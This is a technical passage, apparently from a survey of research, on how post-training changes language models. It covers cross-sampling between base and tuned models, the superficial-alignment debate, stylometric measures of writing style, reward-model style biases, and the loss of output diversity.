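Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed positions matter by having the two models generate responses together. In forward cross-sampling, the base model generates the response, but the tuned model supplies the next token wherever the JS divergence between the models exceeds a threshold. After a set number of these interventions, the base model finishes alone. Reverse cross-sampling swaps the two models' roles. The thresholds for the Qwen models ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 nats.

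The table shows how many tokens it took to bring the base model up to roughly the tuned model's accuracy, or the tuned model down to roughly the base model's. It leaves out interventions in which both models picked the same token.

| Problems | Tuned model | Main writer | Tokens swapped per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
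| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Tuned | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Tuned | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | Over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Tuned | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | Under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | Over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Tuned | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | Under 4.5% |

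On AIME 2025, swapping in 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy slightly above SimpleRL's. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive, though the first few had a measurable effect. When tokens from the base model were swapped into the tuned model's output, most looked reasonable to a human reader but still led the tuned model to wrong answers.

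The forward result follows partly from the design, because the mixture copies the tuned model wherever the two clearly disagree. But the many small differences that remain could have added up. Meng and colleagues prove that if the threshold applies to KL divergence, the remaining divergence between the mixture and the tuned model is at most the threshold times the number of positions without an intervention. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such positions, the bound is 27 nats. In the experiment, any remaining difference had little effect on accuracy.

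The procedure uses the tuned model at every position to decide where to intervene. The base model doesn't have this guidance on its own, so the result doesn't show that it was only 38 tokens away from solving these problems.

Fei and colleagues removed part of that help. Their method inserts words from a much smaller tuned model wherever the base model's top probability falls below a fixed threshold. The small model supplies about 10% of the output tokens. The table gives average accuracy over 11 sets of questions.

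| Family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Large base with inserted words | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

The combination beat both of its parts in every family, and for Llama-2 and OLMo it also beat the large tuned model.

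### Does a small share of shifted tokens mean a superficial change?

The idea that alignment is superficial comes from LIMA, a 2023 paper that got good results from SFT on only 1,000 examples. Lin and colleagues describe it as the hypothesis that post-training may simply teach a model which format to use with users, out of those it already knows. They present their token analysis as direct evidence for this, because few tokens shift, most of those that do are stylistic, and the base model already ranked the factual words first.

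The results from Fei and colleagues also support the hypothesis. If a 7-billion-parameter model can supply everything a 70-billion-parameter base model needs to match its tuned version, the large model's post-training can't have added much knowledge that these tests require. The high overlap between candidate tokens under DAPO and SimpleRL also supports the hypothesis.

However, the share of shifted tokens is weak evidence for any of this, because the low probabilities of even a few shifted tokens multiply over a response. A token that ranks fourth or lower has a base probability of at most one in four, since at least three others are as likely or likelier. At a rate of 7.8%, a 200-token answer contains about 16 such tokens. The base model would therefore write that exact answer at most once in four billion attempts, even if it gave every other token a probability of 1. The KL divergence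 for the whole response can be very large even when the share of shifted tokens is small.

Training meant to add knowledge can shift about the same share of tokens as chat tuning. *ADEPT* (2025) reports shifted shares of 5.6% and 4.4% in two cases of full continual pretraining, in which a model continues learning from ordinary text, usually in a specialised field. If training for content and training for style shift about as many tokens, we can't tell from the share which one happened.

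The share of shifted positions also doesn't track how much a model improves. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO shifted 0.2% of positions and SFT 5.5%, yet GRPO produced the higher average mathematics score for all three starting models. In a cross-sampling test, replacing 10% of DAPO's tokens cut accuracy from 44.8% to under 8.5%, removing essentially all of its advantage.

The label "stylistic" can also mislead, because a word that looks decorative can determine what follows. In an example from Fei and colleagues, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 of them get called back. Asked how many didn't make the cut, Llama-2-70B immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. With "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's" inserted, it worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17. By Lin and colleagues' criteria, "So" and "let's" would probably count as discourse markers.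 Refusals are a clearer case. If "sorry" replaces the first word of an answer to a dangerous request, the user gets no help, even though the rest of the refusal may be unshifted.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "superficial". It can mean that the base model already had the knowledge and skills, and post-training made it use them more reliably. The token evidence fits this meaning fairly well for chat tuning of Llama-2 and for GRPO-style training, but less well for RLRT, which promotes tokens that the base model almost never chose. "Superficial" can also mean that the model's behaviour hardly changed, but a rise in accuracy from 8% to 44% rules that out.

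### What replaying only the tuned model's text misses

Most of these replays use only text from the tuned model, so they miss text that only the base model would have produced. Suppose a base model begins 60% of its answers to some question with "Yes" and 40% with "No". The tuned model always begins with "Yes", and after that the two models continue identically. If we replay the tuned model's answers and compare ranks, every position counts as unshifted, because "Yes" was also the base model's first choice. JS divergence does detect the change, since it is 0.16 nats at the first token and zero everywhere else. But in a 100-token answer, that is a change at 1% of positions, even though the tuned model no longer gives the 40% of answers that began with "No".

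Replaying the base model's answers through the tuned model would expose the loss, since four in ten would begin with "No", a token that the tuned model never writes. It would also show whether the tuned model, after a "No", carries on with the argument or apologises and changes its answer. The tuned model's own text can't show this.

Reverse and forward KL have the same asymmetry, so replaying only the tuned model's outputs through the base model will understate the change when post-training narrows a model's output.

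Averaging the JS divergence at each position of the tuned model's text is an asymmetric analysis, even though JS divergence itself is symmetric. Meng and colleagues prove that the JS divergence between whole responses is a sum over positions, with the preceding text drawn from each model half the time. Each term also weights the two models by how likely each was to have written the text so far. For example, if only the base model ever begins an answer with "No", the tokens after "No" add nothing to the total because the source is already known. The ordinary JS divergence at those positions could still be large. An average over the tuned model's text is therefore useful for locating changes, but it doesn't estimate the JS divergence between responses.

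Forward cross-sampling is less affected by this problem because the base model writes most of the text. But it measures only accuracy, and a model can change many of its answers without becoming less accurate.

The remedy is to replay each model's responses through the other model. The sampling plan already includes responses from both, so this requires only one more scoring pass. The researcher can then report the two sets of results separately, because shifted positions in the tuned model's text show what post-training introduced, while those in the base model's text show what it suppressed. For the rank categories, both sets of responses should come from greedy decoding. JS divergence also works on sampled text, which is more likely to include the less common answers that post-training has removed.

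## Describing the change in writing style

Replaying one model's answers through the other shows which tokens post-training made more or less likely. But a change in style often consists of small differences across hundreds of words, too small to notice in any single token. Stylometry, which measures writing style by counting linguistic features, combines these differences into changes we can name, such as "more nouns made from verbs".

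### Turning text into counts

The simplest features are the frequencies of function words, such as "the", "of", "and" and "but". These words occur in texts on every subject, so their frequencies depend much less on topic than those of nouns do. Scholars have used them since the 1960s to work out who wrote disputed texts.

Other features require software that analyses grammar. A tagger labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and a parser works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. A program can then count constructions, including two discussed below: nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") and present participial clauses ("Smiling at the crowd, she sat down"). The program converts each count to a rate per 1,000 words.

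The linguist Douglas Biber drew up the most widely used list, which has 67 features. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that Biber counted these features in 23 kinds of English and looked for ones that rise and fall together. Stories, for instance, tend to have more past-tense verbs and more third-person pronouns than legal contracts. Biber found six groups of such features and called them dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature rates. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, list the six dimensions as follows:

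| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved (informal, interactive) | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract information | Non-abstract information |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated |

### From counts to a distance

Raw rates are hard to compare because some features are far more common than others. The usual solution is to divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much its rate varies from text to text in a reference collection. The invented example below gives rates per 1,000 words for three features.

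| Feature | Base | Tuned | Standard deviation | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60 | 54 | 12 | −0.50 |
| Nominalisations | 14 | 24 | 8 | +1.25 |
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 4.1 | 1.6 | +1.50 |

Participial clauses have the smallest raw difference but the largest standardised one, because their rate normally varies so little.

Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows devised in 2002 for attributing texts to authors, turns these differences into a single distance. With fᵢ(A) for the rate of feature i in text A, and μᵢ and σᵢ for that feature's mean and standard deviation in the reference collection, the formulas are:

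zᵢ(A) = (fᵢ(A) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Delta(A, B) = (1/n) × Σᵢ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

The means cancel in the subtraction, so Delta is the average size of the standardised differences. In the example, it is (0.50 + 1.25 + 1.50) / 3, or 1.08. Some versions, including the formula in *Automatic Authorship Attribution in the Work of Tirso de Molina* (2023), don't divide by n, which would give 3.25.

Burrows calculated Delta from the most frequent words, but the calculation works for any feature. Delta discards the plus and minus signs of the differences, so you still need the table of separate differences to see what changed. Delta is above zero even for two batches from the same model. With 100 independent texts in each batch, and as much variation between texts as in the reference collection, chance alone would produce a Delta of about 0.11.

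### Llama 3 before and after tuning

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2025) applies Biber's features to two pairs of base and tuned models, Llama 3 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and to GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The team collected 12,000 English texts from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text and had each of the six models continue the first chunk for another 500 words. They then compared the continuations with the original second chunks.

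A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, classified texts by source using only the rates of 66 features. It picked the right one of the seven sources 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model, such as the 8B and 70B base versions. Tuning therefore changed Llama 3's style much more than a ninefold increase in size did.

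The table gives some of the rates that Reinhart and colleagues measured, with the models' rates as percentages of the human rate.

| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | 8B base | 8B tuned | 70B base | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 94% | 224% | 102% | 261% |
| Clauses like "the dog that bit me" | 2.1 | 64% | 180% | 68% | 173% |
| Nominalisations | 14.6 | 88% | 145% | 91% | 151% |
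| Pairs of words or phrases joined by "and" | 6.1 | 92% | 187% | 97% | 170% |
| Adverbs | 71.8 | 102% | 73% | 102% | 75% |

The base models were mostly close to the human rates, while the tuned models wrote in a dense style with many nouns. Comparing the two models directly, as well as with people, can reveal a larger change. The base models used the clauses in the second row less often than people did, and the tuned models used them more often, so tuning raised the rate by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, more than either model's distance from human writing would suggest.

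The tuned models received an instruction to match the style, tone and diction of the text, whereas the base models received only the text. That instruction should have helped the tuned models, so it is more striking that they were further from human style. But because the prompt formats differed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the tuned weights from that of the prompt.

Later work controlled the prompts and lengths more tightly. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base and tuned models continue the same human-written openings in five genres, and kept only continuations within 20% of the human continuation's length. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting at that word that also appears in a huge collection of text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths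 of these runs. In all five genres, the average was highest for human text, lower for base models and lowest for tuned models, though the effect was weak for opinion pieces.

Anand and colleagues also ran the texts through programs that detect AI writing. Pangram, the most accurate, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. Base models may write less like people than the 9.2% suggests, because detectors are probably trained mostly on chatbot text. The team had also filtered out repetitive or broken base-model text, which may have made the rest look more human.

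### Differences by genre, language and prompt

Milička and colleagues ran a similar continuation test on 16 models, using one collection of contemporary British English texts and one of Czech texts. They scored the texts on Biber's six dimensions for English and on eight comparable ones for Czech. For each dimension, they divided the average difference between the model's continuation and the author's by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The model's overall score is the square root of the sum of the squares of these results, and lower is better.

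In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. Its style shifted about as much as a human text's does between its first and second halves. Most models moved towards informational writing and explicit reference.

The change in style varied across texts and genres, which the averages don't show. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which clustered at nearly the same scores on two dimensions. Part of its average shift therefore came from these failures rather than from a general change in style. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Milička and colleagues compared the chat version with a version that simply continues text. On the first two dimensions, the two versions differed mainly in fiction and hardly at all in press and academic texts, so a test using only news articles would have missed most of the change.

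Other results complicate the idea that base models write more like people. The text-continuing version of GPT-3.5, which isn't a true base model because it had already been through RLHF, did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last in English at a temperature of 0. In Czech, neither Llama 3.1 nor OpenAI's older base model, davinci-002, produced usable text, so nobody could check whether the English pattern holds there. The system prompt also mattered, since GPT-3.5 Turbo with ChatGPT's original long prompt was closer in style to GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to itself with a short prompt.

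The best Czech score was about 40, and even the worst models in English scored only slightly higher. It is hard to tell how much worse the Czech texts are, because the score also depends on the number of texts and dimensions. The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so four times as many texts would double the score for the same shift in style. Adding up eight dimensions instead of six also raises the score.

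In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) measured how often 24 surface features, including headers, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", appeared in each model's text, and divided each rate by the rate in human-written text. The average ratio was higher for the tuned model than for its base model in three of four pairs and slightly lower in the fourth, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

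That is weak evidence that tuning doesn't change style, because a few enormous ratios dominate the averages. In the tuned OLMo-1B, the average ratio was about 105, up from 8 in the base model. Headers were about 2,100 times as common as in human text, which contributes 87 of the 105 when averaged over 24 ratios. A significance test on such uneven numbers would miss most real changes. Averaging the logs of the ratios would be more sensitive, although features that a model never uses need separate treatment.

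*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports an apparent reversal. In ten essays, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 28 pieces of markdown formatting and 4 em dashes, while the tuned version used 5 pieces of markdown and no em dashes. Four dashes are weak evidence of a difference. If both models used them equally often, all four would appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time. The gap in markdown is larger, but one or two essays full of lists could account for it.

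### How preference data can produce a style

Preference tuning can create a style that nobody intended. People judge whole responses, so any feature more common in the ones they choose can earn a higher reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection used to train many reward models. When only one response contained a list or similar structure, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

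Even mild preferences like these can have a large effect. A reward model that learned only the 65.5% figure would score a structured response higher than an unstructured one by ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. Suppose the base model uses lists in 5% of its answers. The earlier formula for the ideal solution of preference tuning then gives 9% after tuning if β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1, and 97% if β is 0.1. For jargon, the same calculation gives 6% and 24%. Real rewards depend on many other things, so these figures only show how strongly a low penalty can amplify a slight preference.

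Reward models can also exaggerate the preferences in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, then compared the choices of four Skywork-trained reward models with the majority view of three people. The models' choices differed from the majority view on only about 15% of the pairs for structure, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The preference for lists therefore seems to reflect what people like, at least in short comparisons, while much of the preference for jargon is the reward models' error.

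Length is a similar but smaller problem. Preference models favoured the wordier answer in 60.1% of pairs, even though the extra words were meant to add nothing.

The team trained the reward models further on examples in which the response with the unwanted feature loses, which reduced disagreement about jargon by 17 percentage points and about vagueness by 23. This is good evidence that the training data shape these biases. But the team didn't use the reward models to train a language model, so it remains an inference that a biased reward affects the style of a finished assistant.

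### Correlated features, genre and text length

Many features measure nearly the same thing. A text with more nominalisations usually has more nouns and longer words too, and Delta counts each as a separate difference. In the three-feature example, adding two features that exactly track participial clauses would raise Delta from 1.08 to 1.25 without any change in the texts. Biber's dimensions reduce this problem because they combine features that occur together. But Biber derived them from human writing, and a tuned model may combine features in ways that people rarely do.

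Comparing averages can also miss a change in how much a feature varies between texts. In *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the best single feature for telling human from AI text was the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. Its average was about the same for both, so a standardised difference between averages would be near zero, but the human values varied less. Comparing whole distributions can detect such differences, as Nieth and colleagues do by applying MMD to all 67 features.

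Genre often affects style more than the choice of model does. Rallapalli and colleagues analysed about 468,000 texts by people and 11 models in eight genres. Texts of the same genre from different sources were more alike than texts of different genres from the same source. If a base model continues a prompt as a forum post and the tuned model answers it as an encyclopedia would, most of the difference in style will come from genre. This shift in genre is a real effect of tuning, but it is different from a change in how the model writes forum posts. Comparing the models within each genre separates the two effects.

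Tuned models may also adjust less to genre than people do. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), the main pattern of function-word use clearly separated human essays from Wikipedia entries, but not ChatGPT's essays from its encyclopedia entries.

Genre also affects how easy a difference is to find. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) used a neural network trained to represent style independently of topic. Given the opening of a text, the network had to distinguish the author's continuation from a tuned model's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time; the network was right 100% of the time for podcasts and 55% for academic articles. Nieth and colleagues found that the ranking of models by closeness to human style also changed between genres, so an average over genres can mislead.

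Short texts are a problem because many grammatical features are rare. Humans use about 1.7 present participial clauses per 1,000 words, and at that rate about three-quarters of 150-word responses would contain none. Nieth and colleagues consider Biber's features stable from about 400 tokens and cut all their texts to roughly that length. For stylometry, it would therefore be better to change the earlier sampling plan from ten 200-token responses per prompt to five 400-token responses, which keeps the total number of tokens the same. Equal lengths matter most for the type–token ratio, which falls as a text gets longer and common words recur.

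A single odd document can distort a feature's rate even in a large collection. The base version of Llama 3 8B used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated it 308 times. Counting how many documents contain a feature, as well as how often it occurs, reveals such cases.

### Using stylometry alongside a classifier

A classifier that separates base from tuned text 97% of the time doesn't show which differences it uses. Controls such as shuffling the words or keeping only the markdown narrow these down to a broad type of evidence, but stylometry can identify the specific construction that changed. A developer who learns that participial clauses have more than doubled can look for them in the training data or check whether readers mind them.

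Training a second classifier on the feature counts alone shows how much of the difference they capture. If it reaches 80% accuracy and a classifier trained on the full text reaches 97%, the named features miss much of the difference.

Stylometry also helps to interpret measures that mix style with content. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to compare ways of training models to give less predictable answers. A new idea and a new layout can both change an embedding, so the paper also measures the change in function words. One method, DARLING, changed function words the most and doubled the use of lists, which suggests that much of its apparent novelty was stylistic. The paper's own method changed function words the least.

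Feature counts are almost useless for judging whether a text is true. "The war ended in 1648" and "The war ended in 1748" have identical grammar and function words. Nieth and colleagues point out that the text closest to human style may still be inaccurate or unconvincing as a story.

A comparison of writing style can easily leave out refusals. Reinhart and colleagues dropped any text for which at least one model refused or gave a very short or unusable answer, which reduced their 12,000 texts to 8,290. That makes sense for comparing grammar, but it removes the prompts that a tuned model refuses. A comparison of base and tuned models should count those refusals before discarding them.

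## Measuring how much variety was lost

Post-training can change a model's style or opinions without making its answers less varied. It can also keep the most typical answer and remove most of the others. KL divergence increases with both kinds of change, so variety has to be measured separately.

### Distance and variety

Suppose a base model answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, and the tuned model swaps those percentages. The KL divergence is 1.76 nats in both directions, but the entropy is 0.33 nats before and after, so the answers are as varied as before. Now suppose a base model spreads its answers evenly over ten options and the tuned model always picks the same one. The reverse KL is 2.30 nats, not much more than for the swap, yet the entropy falls from 2.30 nats to zero. The forward KL is infinite because the tuned model dropped options that the base model used,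 but it would also be infinite if the tuned model had dropped only one of the ten.

A small distance does rule out a large loss. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove this for collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. The difference in collision probability between two models can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between them. In the three-answer example, the collision probability is 0.38 for the base model and 0.665 for the tuned model, a difference of 0.285, and the limit is 0.45. The same limit holds for the average similarity between two responses, scored from 0 to 1. But neither quantity can change by more than 1, so the limit is uninformative when the KL divergence is above 1 nat, and the divergence over whole responses is often much larger than that.

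### Scoring a set of responses

Long responses almost never match exactly, so researchers usually score how different the responses are. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured variety per prompt and variety across prompts separately. For variety per prompt, they scored the 16 responses to each of 500 prompts as a set and averaged the scores. For variety across prompts, they took one response to each prompt and scored those 500 together. A model that always answers "17" when asked for a number and "blue" when asked for a colour has no variety per prompt but some across prompts. A model that starts every reply with the same phrase loses variety across prompts too.

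Kirk and colleagues used three scores. One of them, distinct n-grams, is the number of different word sequences of a given length divided by the total number of sequences of that length. Like the type–token ratio, it falls as text gets longer, so they used a version that corrects for length. It measures only wording. For example, "he left at noon" and "at twelve he departed" mean the same thing but share no two-word sequence.

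Mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings. It is better at detecting paraphrases, but it can be close to zero for "the test was positive" and "the test was negative".

Entailment-based diversity deals with that case. A separate model classifies pairs of sentences by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it. The measure suits factual claims and opinions better than fiction, because sentences from two unrelated stories mostly don't imply or contradict each other.

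An average distance also can't show how many different answers there are. Suppose 100 responses form two groups of 50, with identical responses within each group and no similarity between the groups. The mean distance is about 0.5. It is also 0.5 if all 100 responses differ and every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The Vendi score distinguishes these cases by giving an effective number of different responses, which is 2 in the first case and about 19 in the second. To calculate it, every entry in the table of similarities between all n responses is divided by n. The resulting table's eigenvalues add up to 1, and the score is e raised to their entropy. The score still depends on the similarity function, and it can't exceed the number of responses in the sample.

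Kirk and colleagues used their three scores to compare LLaMA 7B after SFT alone with LLaMA 7B after SFT and RLHF. RLHF substantially reduced variety per prompt, and on some scores it also reduced variety across prompts. The loss is clearest for summaries of Reddit posts. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the study found no meaningful difference on general instructions. Because both versions had been through SFT, the comparison doesn't measure any variety that SFT removed from the base model.

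### Branching factor

Anyone who has next-token probabilities can measure variety without comparing responses. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token:

branching factor = exp(entropy of the whole response / number of tokens)

It is the effective number of next tokens the model chooses among at a typical step. In the three-answer example, where each response is one token, it equals the earlier figures of 2.8 for the base model and 1.8 for the tuned model.

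The team drew 50 responses per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks that included knowledge questions, news writing and stories. The tuned models' branching factors were typically two to five times lower than the base models'. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2.

Two choices by Yang and colleagues probably enlarge that gap. They used chat templates for the tuned models, and Yun and colleagues found that these templates reduce variety by themselves. Yang and colleagues also sampled with a top-p of 0.9. In the three-answer example, this removes answer C from the tuned model only, which raises the ratio between the two branching factors from 1.5 to 1.8.

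The branching factor also tends to fall as a response goes on, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, the team replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added more of its own text. So a model narrows its own choices as it writes, and a fair comparison uses the same positions in both models' responses.

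A low branching factor doesn't mean that a model has few possible responses. At a branching factor of 1.2, a 100-token response has the equivalent of 83 million equally likely versions. Those versions might all express one idea in different words, or they might split between two opposite answers depending on a single early token. Yang and colleagues' results show that models with similar average branching factors can differ in how much their answers vary. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its tuned version 1.28. But when the researchers repeatedly resampled one answer per question, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 27.8 points for the base model and 16.4 for the tuned one.

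*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise distinguishes variety in token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks have a known right amount of variety. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) used several such tasks to compare the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. Three came from the Tülu project (SFT only, SFT plus DPO, and the full recipe with reinforcement learning) and one from Meta.

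When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. Across 1,500 answers per model, the tuned models' chi-squared statistic, which measures distance from an even spread, was at least roughly ten times as large as the base models'. Adjusting the temperature did not remove the difference.

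West and Potts then had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that could read their next-move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. In a second game, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even at rock paper scissors and win 86% of the hiding rounds. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

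| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

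The base model did best in every column, although it was far from random. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

In the last test, crowd workers compared pairs of four-line poems on each of four topics. Each topic had five poems from the 70B base model and five from each of two tuned models. A poem from the base model ranked first for originality on all four topics. If the three models were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 81. Poems from the tuned models ranked first for pleasantness on all four topics and for overall preference on three. Judging each model by its single best poem favors a model whose poems are uneven in quality. The test also measures how original one poem seems to a reader, which is related to, but not the same as, how much a model's poems differ from one another.

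### Sameness between models

Using several tuned models can make up for each one's repetition only if the models answer differently from one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. It had 25 models answer each request 50 times and measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. Within one model, the average similarity of the answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a line of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

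A similarity of 0.8 is hard to judge. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer that range only as a guide to the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so that study still shows some convergence, but less than its raw figures suggest.

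A comparison with people is missing. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and a group of human writers might also choose it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Their analysis also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Time was the least varied of twelve metaphor topics when measured by the average distance between one model's answers. It was among the most varied when measured by effective rank, which applies the Vendi score's entropy calculation to the directions in which the embeddings vary. Most answers about time were close together, but the exceptions differed from the rest in many different ways.

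Neither study isolates the effect of post-training. A researcher could do so by checking whether the tuned versions of two model families resemble each other more than the base versions do, using the same prompts and format for all four models.

### Losing errors and losing good answers

Random strings of characters would score high on most measures of variety. Broken code and off-topic text also raise a base model's score, so when fine-tuning removes them, the measures record a loss. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a measure of variety that doesn't count differences between bad outputs.

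They wrote 108 programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input and returned something, and two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results. For 100 story prompts, another language model judged the quality of the stories and how much they overlapped.

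Post-training reduced variety by about 1.5 standard deviations for code and 3.6 for stories when the measure ignored quality, but increased it by about 1.3 for code and 1.5 for stories when the measure took quality into account. The tuned models produced a wider variety of usable outputs because they produced many more usable outputs overall.

This does not mean that their good outputs were more varied. Looking only at valid programs, Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates after preference tuning than after SFT alone. An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 work and 18 of those are different, and a tuned model writes 100, of which 80 work and 40 are different. The tuned model is more useful to someone who wants many different programs. But 90% of the base model's working programs were distinct, compared with 50% of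 the tuned model's. (The second comparison should use equal numbers of working programs, since duplicates become more common as a sample grows.)

The paper's pairwise score for code counts a working program and a broken one as different, which makes the increase harder to interpret. A model that wrote the same working program every time would score zero, but if half of its programs crashed, it would score about 0.5. Counting distinct working programs avoids this problem.

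The result also depends on what counts as quality. In West and Potts's contests, the base model's poems won every prize for originality but had the lowest median rank for preference. A filter based on what readers prefer would remove many of those poems and make the base model look less varied than it is. So it is best to report the share of acceptable outputs separately from the variety among them, and to state the rule for what counted as acceptable.

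### How much variety prompting brings back

A tuned model that rarely gives an answer may have lost the ability to produce it, or may just need a different prompt. The simplest evidence comes from tasks where a model must draw from a distribution. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%. Asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A every time. On some of these tasks, the top answer's log-probability was more than 14 nats above the next answer's, and sampling would need a temperature of about 17 to turn that gap into a 70–30 split.

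Rewording the request for a single draw hardly helped. Eight such prompts, including one that had the model work through a sampling algorithm, gave average total variation distances of 0.43 to 0.52 from the target. Two prompts that asked the model to describe the whole distribution in one response got within 0.03 of the target.

That contrast is limited evidence because the prompt stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. A test with opinion surveys is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 survey questions and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people. The total variation distance between the combined answers and the real results was 0.46. Asking the model once for the whole distribution of answers reduced the distance to 0.22. The model therefore had more information about the range of human opinion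 than its individual answers showed. But this is information about people, and it doesn't show that fine-tuning preserved the base model's own distribution.

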